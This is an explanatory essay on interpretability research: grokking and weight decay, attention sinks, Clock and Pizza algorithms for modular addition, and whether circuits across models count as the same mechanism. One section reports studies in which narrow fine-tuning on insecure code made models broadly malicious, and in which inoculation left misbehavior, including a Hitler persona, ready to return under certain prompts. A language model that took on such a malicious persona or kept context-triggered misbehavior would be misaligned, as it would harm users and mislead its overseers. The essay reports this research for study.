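A simpler model shows how an explanation can cover cases with and without weight decay. Gning and Dohmatob (2026), in *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon*, studied a network that must label examples +1 or −1. Each example has one informative feature of strength ε and *d* features of pure noise, which the network can use to memorize. After long training, the weight of the informative feature in the network's answer is

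θ = max(0, 1 − λ/(ε*q*))

where λ is the strength of weight decay and *q* is the share of the training labels that the noise cannot fit. With *n* examples, *q* is roughly 1 − *d*/*n*. In one experiment there were 400 examples and 360 noise features, so *q* was about 0.1. With ε = 0.01, the formula gives θ = 0 once λ reaches 0.001, and at that strength the network indeed failed to generalize. With ε = 0.1, the same weight decay leaves θ at 0.9, and the network grokked. It also grokked with no weight decay at all. In this model, the effect of weight decay depends on the strength of the signal and on the amount of data, but the interaction follows from a single short formula, much as in the example of the three steps. The price is that the network already has the informative feature as an input, whereas a real one has to discover it.

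Researchers do not agree on how far these results extend. In *The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking* (2026), networks that learned several tasks at once never grokked without weight decay. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) calls the role of weight decay "somewhat debated". It also says that, as far as its authors know, networks that predict quantities instead of categories cannot grok without weight decay, although Kumar and colleagues had already reported a case in which one did. According to a survey of earlier work in *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock* (2026), penalties that favor sparse or low-rank weights can also produce delayed generalization. That fits the efficiency account reasonably well, because Varma and colleagues proved their result for a family of weight penalties that includes standard weight decay.

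Generalization without weight decay may not last, either. In *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking*, Prakash and Martin (2026) trained networks for up to 10 million steps, far longer than usual. Networks that had grokked later stopped generalizing, even though their training data had not changed and they still answered every training question correctly. On handwritten digits, test accuracy fell to about 50%, and weight decay made the drop smaller. *Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers* (2026) reports a similar late collapse that also depends on weight decay. Prakash and Martin point out that the two-circuit account did not predict this because it assumes weight decay. A researcher who remembered that assumption would at least have known not to rely on the account in these runs.

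### Why attention collects on the first token

Grokking is mostly a laboratory phenomenon, but attention sinks occur in nearly all ordinary language models. An attention sink is a head that puts most of its attention on the first token of a text, even when that token is irrelevant. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (Gu, Pang and colleagues, 2024) counted a head as a sink if it gave the first token more than 30% of its attention on average. By this measure, 99% of the heads in one version of Meta's LLaMA3 were sinks, as were 77% in the older GPT2-XL.

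A common explanation for attention sinks is that a head's attention weights must add up to 1, because the head puts its score for each position through softmax, the same function that turns logits into probabilities. If a head normally attends to people's names and the text contains none, it still has to distribute all of its attention. Spreading it evenly would mix irrelevant information into the model's calculations. The first token is visible from every later position, and attention placed there does little harm because the information that heads copy from it is usually close to zero. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey, describes this as a structural weakness of softmax.

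Xiao and colleagues, who named attention sinks in 2023, attributed them to softmax, which makes the attention weights add up to 1. This account implies that sinks should disappear if that constraint is removed. Gu and colleagues later tested this by training small models with different rules for computing attention. One was the sigmoid function, which turns each score into a number between 0 and 1 independently of the other scores.

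| Rule | Weights add up to 1 | Heads that are sinks | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | Yes | 18.18% | 3.73 |
| Sigmoid | No | 0.44% | 3.70 |
| Sigmoid, rescaled to add up to 1 | Yes | 30.24% | 3.74 |

The last row is the most informative because sinks returned when the attention weights again had to add up to 1, so the sigmoid function itself had not prevented them. In models with about a billion parameters, switching from softmax to the unscaled sigmoid cut the share of sinks from 45.11% to 2.46%, with slightly worse predictions.

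Gu and colleagues also added an artificial position that contained no information, and 73% of heads used it as a sink, while none used the first token. When they gave that position a large fixed content instead, almost no heads used it, and between 11% and 26% used the first token, depending on the content. This supports the idea that heads need a harmless place for spare attention.

*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) formalizes the argument for a task in which a model must respond only when a trigger appears. It proves that a softmax model with low error must form a sink at every non-trigger position, but that a model whose attention weights don't have to add up to 1 can do the task without sinks. Small one-layer models behaved as the theorem predicts.

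Most of the other moderators that Gu and colleagues found do not follow from the account. Sinks appeared only after one or two thousand training steps, and they disappeared when the model had too little training data. Raising weight decay from 0 to 0.5 increased the share of sinks from 15% to 41%, but at a strength of 5 almost none remained. All of these models used softmax, so the need for attention weights to add up to 1 cannot by itself explain the differences. It also does not determine which token becomes the sink. Gu and colleagues moved the sink to the second or third position by always placing the same token there during training.

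One of the surprises followed from the architecture. When a text consisted of a single repeated token, sinks vanished in LLaMA and Mistral models but not in GPT2-XL. Gu and colleagues proved that, with the methods LLaMA and Mistral use to represent position, identical tokens at the start of a text have identical internal states, so nothing distinguishes the first one. GPT-2 adds a different set of numbers at each position, which keeps the internal states distinct. Someone could in principle have predicted this, but the proof appears to have been a response to the observation.

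### Sinks that disappear while softmax stays

Later work showed that the original account's moderator was too narrow. *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (2025) kept softmax but multiplied each head's output by a gate, a learned number that can be close to zero. Models trained this way on 3.5 trillion tokens had no attention sinks. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) notes that such a gate leaves the softmax weights unchanged, so they still add up to 1.

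Taken literally, the account wrongly predicts attention sinks in these models. The reasoning behind it still holds, because a head with a gate can output nothing without needing a sink. The better moderator is whether a head can output nothing without a sink. Relaxing the requirement that attention weights sum to one is one way to allow this, and gating is another.

A short calculation connects the two kinds of fix. Suppose the softmax sum includes an extra term e<sup>*b*</sup> that belongs to no token. The weight of token *t* is then

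e<sup>*s<sub>t</sub>*</sup> / (*S* + e<sup>*b*</sup>) = (e<sup>*s<sub>t</sub>*</sup> / *S*) × *S* / (*S* + e<sup>*b*</sup>)

where *s<sub>t</sub>* is the token's score and *S* is the sum of e<sup>*s<sub>t</sub>*</sup> over all tokens. The first factor is the ordinary softmax weight, and the second is a gate between 0 and 1. If *S* is 1 and e<sup>*b*</sup> is 9, the head's output shrinks to a tenth. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) proves this equivalence for a model with a learned value of *b*. It also explains why an artificial position with no content worked for Gu and colleagues, since such a position scales down a head's output in the same way.

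A rival account also predicts that sigmoid attention should reduce sinks. *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026) traces sinks to differences between positions in how much the information that heads collect varies. The first token has no earlier tokens to average over, so its values vary more than those of later positions. This activates a few unusually strong neurons, and the resulting extreme values attract attention. Sigmoid attention makes the first token less of an outlier, so experiments with it cannot distinguish the two accounts. The paper proposes keeping softmax and rescaling the values within each head. That would be a more useful test because rescaling gives a head no new way to do nothing. If sinks exist to let heads do nothing, there would be little reason to expect rescaling to remove them.

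### Emergent misalignment and the context of bad examples

Researchers explained attention sinks before the decisive experiments, but they found an important moderator of emergent misalignment before they had an explanation for it. Emergent misalignment is broad bad behavior in a language model after fine-tuning on narrow bad examples. Betley and colleagues, who reported it in 2025, fine-tuned models to write code with security flaws without warning the user. The models then sometimes gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code.

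The same study included a control in which models were trained on conversations where users asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class. The code was just as insecure, but these models did not become broadly misaligned. So the first paper on the effect had already shown, by comparing behavior and without a tested account of the mechanism, that the effect depends on the context of the bad examples.

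According to the persona account, language models learn from their training text to imitate many kinds of people. Code that secretly endangers its user is typical of a malicious character, so fine-tuning on it may strengthen that character and lead to other malicious behavior. A helpful teacher might write the same code for a security class, so those examples do not favor a malicious character. Later in 2025, researchers at OpenAI found an internal feature associated with a "toxic persona" and could increase or reduce misaligned behavior by adjusting it.

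The account also suggests that instructions given during training are a moderator. If an instruction already tells the model to be malicious, the bad examples are what one would expect, so training on them should change the model's usual character less. Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, added the sentence "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training examples and left it out when they tested the models. This greatly reduced emergent misalignment in two model families, although models trained on insecure code continued to write it.

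The persona account was more useful here than the earlier finding about the security class. Someone who knew only that finding might well have predicted the opposite result, because a harmless context had prevented misalignment and an openly malicious one might seem likely to make it worse. But the experiment does not rule out other explanations. A model could simply learn to associate bad behavior with the added sentence, whether or not it represents anything like a character.

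Wichers and colleagues (2025), in another paper called *Inoculation Prompting*, tried to predict how much such an instruction helps. In their theory, the effect of training depends on how strongly the instruction already brings out the trait. Past a certain point, training should weaken the trait rather than strengthen it. They tested this with harmless traits such as playfulness and brevity, and saw a case of this "overinoculation". They describe the theory's strongest assumption as being that training changes behavior with and without the instruction in a roughly constant proportion.

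### When the bad behavior returns

Inoculation often makes bad behavior conditional on context instead of removing it. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) describes how the behavior can return when someone restores the training instruction, paraphrases it or refers to it indirectly. This is consistent with both the persona account and the simpler idea that the model has learned an association.

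*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński et al., 2026) measured how much of the behavior suppressed by inoculation returns under different test instructions. Dubiński and colleagues trained models on data that leads them to identify as Adolf Hitler, and inoculated them with a training instruction to answer personal questions as a well-known 20th-century person might. None of the models identified as Hitler without an instruction at test time, but 90% of answers did with the training instruction. Inoculation also reduced misaligned answers from 11% to 2%, but the rate rose to 13% under some other test instructions, higher than in models that had never been inoculated.

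With a different inoculation instruction, which told the model to adopt an unexpected character when roleplaying, the reduction was only from 11% to 6%. One of the prompts that increased misalignment in these models was "Adopt a HHH LLM character", where HHH stands for helpful, honest and harmless. This fits poorly with a simple persona account, on which asking for a harmless character should make harmful answers rarer. Perhaps the prompt had this effect because any request to adopt a character resembles the roleplaying instruction. That explanation is plausible, but it came after the result, and it relies on the form of the prompt instead of the character it describes.

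*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) compared the model's internal state just before answering a test prompt with its state under the inoculation instruction. The more similar the two states were, the more strongly the prompt tended to restore the suppressed behavior. This similarity predicted the behavior's return better than measures based on the text alone. That is close to the comparison the predicted-variation version needs, between forecasts made with and without information from inside the model. But a researcher can calculate the similarity without knowing what the shared state represents, so the result is stronger evidence for the value of looking inside the model than for the persona account.

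## Different algorithms for the same task: modular addition

The two-circuit account of grokking does not explain how the generalizing circuit adds. Researchers who have examined such circuits disagree about whether networks that add equally well all use the same algorithm.

Modular addition works like a clock, on which 3 hours after 10 is 1. The count starts again at the modulus, which is 12 on a clock and usually larger in these experiments, such as 59 or 113. Many of the networks answer every question correctly, including ones they never saw in training, so their accuracy does not reveal their method.

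### Adding angles

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, reverse-engineered a one-layer transformer trained on 30% of the possible sums modulo 113. The transformer used the following algorithm, which other researchers later named Clock.

1. The network represents each number as a point on a circle. The number *a* becomes (cos *wa*, sin *wa*), where *w* = 2π*k*/*p*, *p* is the modulus and *k* is a whole number called the frequency. On an ordinary clock *p* is 12 and *k* is 1, so each hour is 30° further round.
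2. It multiplies the coordinates of the two points to get the angle of the sum. For example, cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos *wa* cos *wb* − sin *wa* sin *wb*.
3. It gives each possible answer *c* the score cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when *c* is the correct answer.

One circle is enough in principle, but the correct answer scores only slightly higher than its neighbors. With a modulus of 113 and a frequency of 1, it scores 1 and they score 0.998. The network added up the scores from five circles with different frequencies, so a wrong answer close to the right one on one circle was usually far from it on another.

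The formula, summed over the five frequencies, explained 95% of the variance in the network's scores. Performance fell to chance when Nanda and colleagues removed those frequencies and improved slightly when they removed all the others. This suggests that the network's performance depended almost entirely on those five.

### Averaging points

Later that year, in *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained similar networks on addition modulo 59 and found that some use a different algorithm. They called it Pizza because it works inside the circle, where each answer corresponds to a pair of opposite slices.

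1. The network places the two numbers on a circle, as in Clock.
2. It averages the two points. The midpoint is cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2) × (cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)/2), sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)/2)), so it lies at half the angle of the sum, or directly opposite.
3. It doubles that angle by taking absolute values, using the fact that |cos *t*| − |sin *t*| is roughly cos 2*t*. This also makes the two opposite directions equivalent.
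4. It gives each answer *c* the score |cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)).

The approximation in step 3 is crude. When *t* is 22.5°, the left side is 0.54 and the right side is 0.71. Real networks get closer by combining more terms. One that Zhong and colleagues analyzed used 44 neurons for a single circle.

Pizza's formula is Clock's formula multiplied by a factor that depends on how far apart the two inputs are. Here are the results for four sums that equal 8 on a 12-hour clock with one circle.

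| Sum | Clock: score for 8 | Clock: score for 7 or 9 | Pizza: score for 8 | Pizza: score for 7 or 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 + 4 | 1 | 0.87 | 1 | 0.87 |
| 3 + 5 | 1 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| 2 + 6 | 1 | 0.87 | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| 1 + 7 | 1 | 0.87 | 0 | 0 |

In the last row, Pizza gives all twelve answers a score of 0. The numbers 1 and 7 are opposite each other on the circle, so their midpoint is its center. The midpoint of 2 and 8 is also the center, even though their sum is 10 rather than 8. Once the network has averaged the points, no later step can distinguish 1 + 7 from 2 + 8.

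Adding more circles helps, but does not always determine the answer. Doubling the frequency puts 1 and 7 at the same point, which narrows the answer to 2 or 8, and no other frequency on a 12-hour clock can separate those two. The networks that Zhong and colleagues trained did not have this problem because they added modulo 59, which is odd, so no two numbers are exactly opposite. A network can then combine several imperfect circles to get every sum right.

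### Telling the algorithms apart

Zhong and colleagues compared two transformers in detail, one with ordinary attention and one with constant attention, where the heads give every position the same weight whatever the input. They concluded that the first used the Clock algorithm and the second used the Pizza algorithm.

For each of three circles in the constant-attention network, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the scores, and the Clock formula about 75%. The two formulas are so similar that even a perfect Pizza network's scores would have a correlation of about 0.90 with Clock's, so the 75% alone might have been mistaken for decent support for Clock. A good fit is therefore weak evidence of which algorithm a network uses until someone has also tested the rival formula.

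A second test compared how slightly moving the point for *a* changes an answer's score with how moving the point for *b* does. In Pizza, only the average of the points matters, so the two effects should be the same, whereas in Clock the effect of moving one point depends on where the other is. The two effects were 99.4% similar in the constant-attention network and 33.4% similar in the ordinary one.

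In the most convincing test, Zhong and colleagues intervened by keeping only some of each network's circles. The constant-attention network's accuracy was 32.8% with one circle and 91.4% with three. Its errors came where Pizza predicts them, with accuracy dropping to zero at particular distances between the inputs. The ordinary network still answered every question correctly with three circles.

### Attention as a moderator

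The Clock algorithm requires multiplication, which is hard for a network's ordinary layers. They add up their inputs and set negative results to zero, which makes absolute values easy to compute but not products. Attention can multiply because a head scales the information at a position by a weight that also depends on the input. If that weight is constant, the head can only add.

This suggests that networks should favor Clock when attention plays a larger role. Zhong and colleagues tested this by mixing constant and ordinary attention in different proportions. As the share of ordinary attention (the "attention rate") rose, networks switched fairly sharply from Pizza to Clock. Wider networks switched at a higher attention rate. They suggest this is because widening a network makes its non-attention layers more capable, while each attention weight remains a single number.

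They also extended the boundary between the algorithms to a width of 1,024, though the networks they had used to draw it were at most 512 wide. The extended boundary suggested that even a network with fully ordinary attention might use Pizza at that width, and after several tries they found one that did.

If Clock and Pizza are different mechanisms, they are a clear counterexample to the strict fixed-mechanism version of the reply to Cronbach. They show that perfect agreement in behavior does not guarantee a shared mechanism, although one small task can't settle what usually happens.

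The predicted-variation version gets only partial support. The need for multiplication explains why the attention rate matters and in which direction. But Zhong and colleagues drew the boundary with logistic regression, a purely statistical method, and anyone could have extended it to wider networks without knowing about multiplication. It is also unclear from "several tries" how often the forecast failed. And the boundary describes only networks that arranged their numbers in recognizable circles, which were 34% of the one-layer transformers and 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers. The rest produced lines or more complicated curves that the account did not cover.

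### An approximate Chinese remainder theorem

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) that Clock and Pizza are two ways of carrying out a single, more abstract algorithm. This algorithm resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, which lets people replace a calculation that uses a large modulus with several that use smaller ones.

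Take 4 + 5 modulo 6. Since 4 is even and 5 is odd, the sum is odd, so the answer must be 1, 3 or 5. Dividing by 3 leaves a remainder of 1 for 4 and 2 for 5. The remainders add up to 3, so the sum is a multiple of 3 and the answer must be 0 or 3. Only 3 is on both lists. Mathematicians call each list a coset.

The theorem requires a modulus that splits into factors with no common divisor, as 6 splits into 2 and 3. A prime such as 59 can't be split this way, yet networks easily learn to add modulo 59. McCracken and colleagues explain this with approximate cosets. With a modulus of 66, a neuron that follows a cosine wave of frequency 11 responds equally to 0, 6, 12 and every other multiple of 6, which together form an exact coset. With a modulus of 67, the wave's height is 1 at 0, 0.996 at 6 and 0.982 at 12, so the neuron responds almost equally to these numbers. Each frequency therefore gives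 an approximate set of candidates, and the correct answer is the one that ranks high for every frequency.

This account implies that the number of frequencies a network needs should grow with the logarithm of the modulus. For one choice of winning margin and how reliably the network must reach it, the number needed is the natural logarithm of the modulus, which is 4.7 for a modulus of 113. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied used five. This match is weaker evidence than it seems, because other choices give other numbers, and McCracken and colleagues concede that they don't know which choices are realistic. The general pattern has better support, since the number of frequencies grew roughly logarithmically in networks of several designs, with moduli up to several thousand.

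They also trained networks with many combinations of learning rate and weight decay, using ten seeds for each. When they replaced the neurons with fitted waves, accuracy stayed at 100% for a large share of the combinations. Transformers with several layers needed a more complicated formula after the first layer. The abstract account also explains the curves that Zhong and colleagues could not classify. These curves appear when a researcher plots a component from one circle against a component from another, so the circles may have been there all along. This fits *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026), which calls the circular arrangement a robust regularity across studies of modular addition.

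When a network has a single hidden layer and no learned representation of its inputs, the number of frequencies it uses is about half the modulus, or 29 for a modulus of 59. Adding a layer or a learned representation reduces this to a handful. McCracken and colleagues discovered this effect but do not know why it occurs.

### Whether Clock and Pizza are really different

In December 2025, several of the same researchers published *On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025), which examined the two networks that Zhong and colleagues had released. They looked at the inputs to the neurons just after the attention layer. In Clock, these inputs should lie on a circle, at the angle of the sum. In both networks, they instead filled a disc, as Pizza predicts. The neurons in both networks also responded most strongly when the two numbers were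 close together, which Zhong and colleagues had regarded as the mark of Pizza.

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues then compared hundreds of newly trained networks by where their neurons responded most strongly. On a statistical measure of distance, networks with constant attention and those with ordinary attention were only 0.02 to 0.03 apart. Both were at least 0.17 from networks that receive the two numbers' representations side by side instead of added together. The researchers conclude that Clock is possible in theory but does not occur naturally.

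That conclusion is too strong. In their own comparison, they still found what they call a "very strong difference" between the two kinds of attention using the measure based on moving each point, although the groups overlapped and no measure always separated them. Some neurons in the networks with ordinary attention responded to the angle of the sum, which requires multiplication. A shared disc also does not explain why one of the published networks made no errors with three circles while the other got 8.6% of questions wrong.

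Clock and Pizza seem more likely to be the ends of a range. Zhong and colleagues had themselves suggested that hybrids exist, and in a network with ordinary attention they saw a Pizza-like pattern appear early in training and then fade. If so, the attention rate changes how much a network multiplies, and the counterexample to the fixed-mechanism version is weaker than it first appeared.

The comparison also points to a moderator that is easier to predict. A network that first adds the two points keeps only their midpoint. One that receives them side by side keeps both angles, and the possible pairs of angles form the surface of a doughnut. The pair 1 and 7 and the pair 2 and 8 occupy different points on that surface, so the network can distinguish them. Someone could work this out from the network's design before training it. Zhong and colleagues had already noticed that the two designs behave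 very differently, but left the reason to future work.

### Generality and detail

The approximate remainder theorem covers all of these designs because it doesn't specify how a network builds its lists of candidates. For the same reason, it is little help in predicting the errors of any one network. It implies that errors should become rarer as a network learns more frequencies, but not that a single Pizza circle fails on 1 + 7, because a Clock circle fits the same description and gets that sum right.

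A narrower account can predict errors in much more detail. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, studied two-layer networks that add the representations of their inputs and have enough neurons to use every frequency evenly. For mathematical convenience, their main derivation assumes neurons that square their input, so Pizza's extra factor appears squared. A standard identity then splits each frequency's score into three waves:

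cos²(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2) cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)) = ½ cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)) + ¼ cos(*w*(2*a* − *c*)) + ¼ cos(*w*(2*b* − *c*))

When the network adds up all the frequencies, each wave largely cancels out except at its own peak. The first wave peaks at the correct answer, and the other two each peak at twice one of the inputs. For 3 + 8 modulo 23, the correct answer 11 gets a score of 10.5 (in suitable units), 6 and 16 get 4.75, and every other answer gets −1. If damage or noise caused such a network to make an error, 6 and 16 would be the most likely wrong answers, a prediction that doesn't follow from the remainder theorem.

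After training, He and colleagues also changed the function that the neurons apply. The original function sets negative inputs to zero. Replacing it with the absolute value or the square left accuracy at 100%, while passing the input through unchanged or cubing it reduced accuracy to about 4%, which is chance for 23 possible answers. This makes sense if the network depends on treating opposite directions alike, as the Pizza algorithm does. The formula for the errors would not hold for a network with only a few frequencies, or for one that receives its inputs side by side.

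The more general description still helps researchers recognize a mechanism in a new setting. *Assign and Add* (2026) studied a model trained on a more complex form of arithmetic and found a neuron that almost perfectly matched a wave pattern Andrey Gromov had derived for modular addition in 2023. Researchers knew what to look for because of the earlier work, which is the kind of help we would expect under the re-test version.

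*A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) discusses a larger case, the language model Llama-3.1-8B. Feucht and colleagues found that the model reuses one compact circuit for ordinary addition and for questions such as which month comes six months after August. The paper argues that this reuse gives people reason to trust the model on new sums, as long as the same circuit continues to control the answer. The argument supports expecting success in general, but it would not help predict which month the model might get wrong.

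Two networks can use an algorithm with the same formulas but differ in how many neurons carry it out. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) trained networks on addition modulo 31 with many different learning rules, the procedures that work out how each neuron should change and then update its weights. Every rule that led to grokking produced the same wave-based algorithm, and none produced Pizza. But the number of neurons that effectively carried out the algorithm varied widely. Under a standard rule, it was about 154 of the 256 in the first hidden layer. When the researchers gave every neuron a learning signal of the same size, the number rose to 254, while accuracy on new questions fell only from 99.8% to 97.6%.

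The networks that spread the work over more neurons performed better when the researchers deleted neurons at random. The more concentrated networks learned subtraction about twice as fast, largely by drawing on neurons they had barely used. These differences depend on something other than the shared algorithm. According to Sager and colleagues, a neuron stays in use if its learning signal is strong compared with the other forces acting on its weights, such as weight decay. Circuit size varied little between seeds, so someone who knows the learning rule could predict it fairly well before training.

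## When two circuits count as the same mechanism

Two networks may add with the same formulas while one uses far more neurons than the other. Whether they have the same mechanism depends on whether only the algorithm matters or the neurons matter too. The dispute over Clock and Pizza was partly about this question. To test whether mechanisms stay the same where effects change, researchers must first define "the same" and find a measurement that tracks it.

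### Five ways for circuits to correspond

In *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited*, Trott imagines a researcher who finds that heads 1 and 2 in layer 4 of a small language model are "noun phrase heads", which link adjectives to the nouns they describe. If someone retrained the model from another seed, the researcher would have no reason to expect the heads with those numbers to do the same job, because the numbering within a layer is arbitrary. The researcher therefore has to say what, if anything, should carry over. Neuroscientists face the same problem because no two brains are alike. They compare cells by features such as gene expression, connections and firing rate.

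Trott proposes five ways in which circuits in different networks might correspond. The last column of the table applies them to induction circuits, which let a model continue a sequence it has seen earlier in the text. In these circuits, a previous-token head records which token came before each position, and an induction head uses those records to find which token followed the current one when it last appeared.

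| Respect | Example | Induction circuits |
|---|---|---|
| Function | Disabling the heads disrupts the same behavior in each network | Present in models of many sizes |
| Development | The heads appear after a similar amount of training | Similar timing across models |
| Position | The heads are at a similar depth in each network | Similar relative depth |
| Relation to other parts | The heads always receive information from the same kind of head | A previous-token head feeds an induction head |
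| Geometry | The heads' weights lie in the same region of the space of possible weights | Untested, as far as Trott knows |

Trott treats a shared function as the minimum standard and the other four as further evidence. They can disagree, as Trott found when testing two of them, development and position, in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*. The test used previous-token heads, which are simple enough to occur in very small models. The networks came from Pythia, a family of open language models whose developers released several seeds of the smaller sizes, along with copies saved during training. Trott took nine seeds at each of four sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, and measured every head at 16 points in training while the networks processed English stories. For a text of *n* tokens, a head's score was

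*R* = (1/(*n* − 1)) × Σ *A*(*i*, *i* − 1)

Here *A*(*i*, *i* − 1) is the share of the head's attention from token *i* that goes to the previous token, and the sum runs from the second token to the last. A head that attended only to the previous token would score 1.

The highest score in each network typically began to climb around training step 1,000, after about 2 billion tokens. A single curve fitted to all 36 networks explained 95% of the variance. The trajectories of two seeds of the same size had an average correlation of 0.99, and those of networks of different sizes 0.95. The positions of the heads varied much more. In the smallest model, which has six layers, the heads tended to form in either layer 3 or layer 4, and across sizes they tended only somewhat toward the middle layers.

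The correlations overstate the agreement on timing, because any two curves that stay near zero and then rise to a plateau will be strongly correlated. Few of the measurements came after step 1,000, so the date of onset is also approximate. The differences between model sizes are more informative. Larger models developed these heads earlier and faster, and their best heads scored higher. The predicted-variation version needs regularities like this one. But without an account of why size matters, this regularity is still an effect-level finding, about heads instead of behavior, and could decay like any other.

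Trott also identified the heads by their attention patterns, without disabling them to test what the networks use them for. The study therefore shows that heads with similar attention patterns appear at similar times, but not whether they perform the same function.

### Circuits that differ only in appearance

Researchers often compare circuits by counting the connections they share. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) show that this can be misleading. They gave five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, a copying task. Each prompt contained five unrelated words, a target word, ten more words and then the first five again, so the correct next word was the target. The words were all rare in some prompts and all common in others, but the rule was always the same.

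They divided the words into four frequency bands and added a control condition that sampled words by their natural frequency. For each model and condition, they extracted a circuit three times, with new words each time, which gave 75 circuits. The extraction method goes through a model's connections and removes each one that makes little difference to the output.

The circuits looked specialized. Those for rare words were larger in four of the five models, and in every model circuits from the same band overlapped slightly more than circuits from different bands. In the largest model, the average overlap (the number of connections in both circuits divided by the number in either) was 0.385 within a band and 0.366 between bands.

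Makou and colleagues then tested whether the differences mattered. They started with the connections that appeared in all five conditions and added those that appeared in only one. If the added connections were specialized, they should have helped mainly with words in the band where they were found. In the largest model, they raised accuracy by 75.6 percentage points on that band and by 73.3 points on the others. Across the five models, the gain on the other bands was 81% to 97% as large as the gain on the original band. The connections found in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance in every model with more than 70 million parameters.

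Makou and colleagues also ran a test that did not depend on the extracted circuits. They patched a model's internal state at the end of one prompt into a run on another. Models with more than 70 million parameters then gave the first prompt's answer at least 94% of the time, and the rate was almost the same whether or not the two prompts came from the same band.

Redundancy probably explains the mismatch. If a model can pass the same information along several routes, the extraction method can remove any one of them, and slight differences between prompts determine which one remains. Even circuits from the same band in the largest model shared only 21% to 27% of their connections across all three extractions, yet each worked about as well on the others' prompts as on its own.

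A common way of evaluating circuits hides all this. Many researchers keep every outgoing connection of the circuit's components, including connections the method did not select. Makou and colleagues compared this with keeping only the selected connections. Keeping every connection raised the accuracy of the core shared by all five conditions by 22 points in the smallest model and by 85 points in the largest, from about 12% to about 97%.

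To check that their test could detect different mechanisms, Makou and colleagues trained ten small transformers to copy a word from the prompt after one cue and to recall a memorized answer after another. Ablations confirmed that six of the networks relied on different components for the two rules. In those six, connections specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other.

The copying result has limits. Connections did help slightly more on their own band, by 1.6 to 2.9 points. This advantage disappeared when Makou and colleagues set removed signals to zero instead of replacing them with signals from altered prompts, but zeroing them also left the larger models close to chance, where a small advantage would be hard to see. Their tests also could not detect specialization inside a single component, such as a head that handles rare and common words differently.

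### Circuits that fail on variants of their own task

The opposite mistake is to find one circuit where a model uses several mechanisms. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) demonstrated this in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* by mixing two tasks, addition and entity binding. In entity binding, a model reads that the key is in box D and the rose is in box C, and must then say what box D contains. They scored each circuit so that 1 means it matches the full model and 0 means it does no better than no circuit.

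In Llama-3.1-8B, the addition circuit scored −0.17 on entity binding, and the entity-binding circuit scored 0.12 on addition, so the model evidently handles the two tasks differently. But a circuit extracted from an equal mixture of both tasks scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on entity binding, and a researcher who saw only those scores could have taken it for a single mechanism. About 28% of the mixture circuit's connections appeared in both separate circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit and 55% only in the entity-binding circuit.

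Rai and colleagues asked whether this also happens within one task. They varied the syntax, complexity or subject matter of four tasks, extracted a circuit from each variant in up to three models, and tested each circuit on the other variants of the same task. They counted a transfer as a failure if the circuit did worse than the variant's own circuit by more than the estimated noise.

| Task | Both directions | One direction | Neither |
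|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the right name | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Continuing a repeated sequence | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Some failures were large. In Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit extracted from questions about the first object in a list scored 0.93 on those questions but 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

Of the 86 one-way transfers, 70 come from entity binding, so the total needs careful interpretation. One-way transfer is also ambiguous, because it could mean that two mechanisms partly overlap or that one includes the other. For example, a circuit from sums of three numbers also explained sums of two, but a circuit from sums of two did not explain sums of three. That seems like weak evidence that the model adds in two different ways. The seven pairs that failed to transfer in either direction are better evidence of separate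 mechanisms.

### Why the two studies reached different conclusions

Makou and colleagues changed only which words appeared, while Rai and colleagues changed features that could alter what a model has to do, such as the number of people in a sentence or the position of the object in question. The two studies agree on copying, the one kind of task they share. When the copying task was to continue a repeated sequence, all nine pairs of variants transferred in both directions.

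The two teams also used different standards for transfer. In the largest Pythia model, circuits from rarer words were 92.1% accurate on more common words, while circuits from more common words were 71.7% accurate on rarer ones. Rai and colleagues might have counted that as one-way transfer. Makou and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the larger size of the rare-word circuits, which contain most of the connections in the common-word circuits. When they repeated the experiment on subject-verb agreement, where the rare-word circuits were not consistently larger, the asymmetry reversed in four of the five models.

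Rai and colleagues compared circuits of equal size, each with 5% of the model's connections, so size cannot directly explain their asymmetries. But a harder variant may need more connections than an easier one, even if the model processes both in the same way. They also estimated noise by resampling the test questions, which does not show how much a circuit's score would change if they extracted it again. It would help to apply the other study's test to their variants by adding one variant's specific connections to a shared core and checking which variants benefit.

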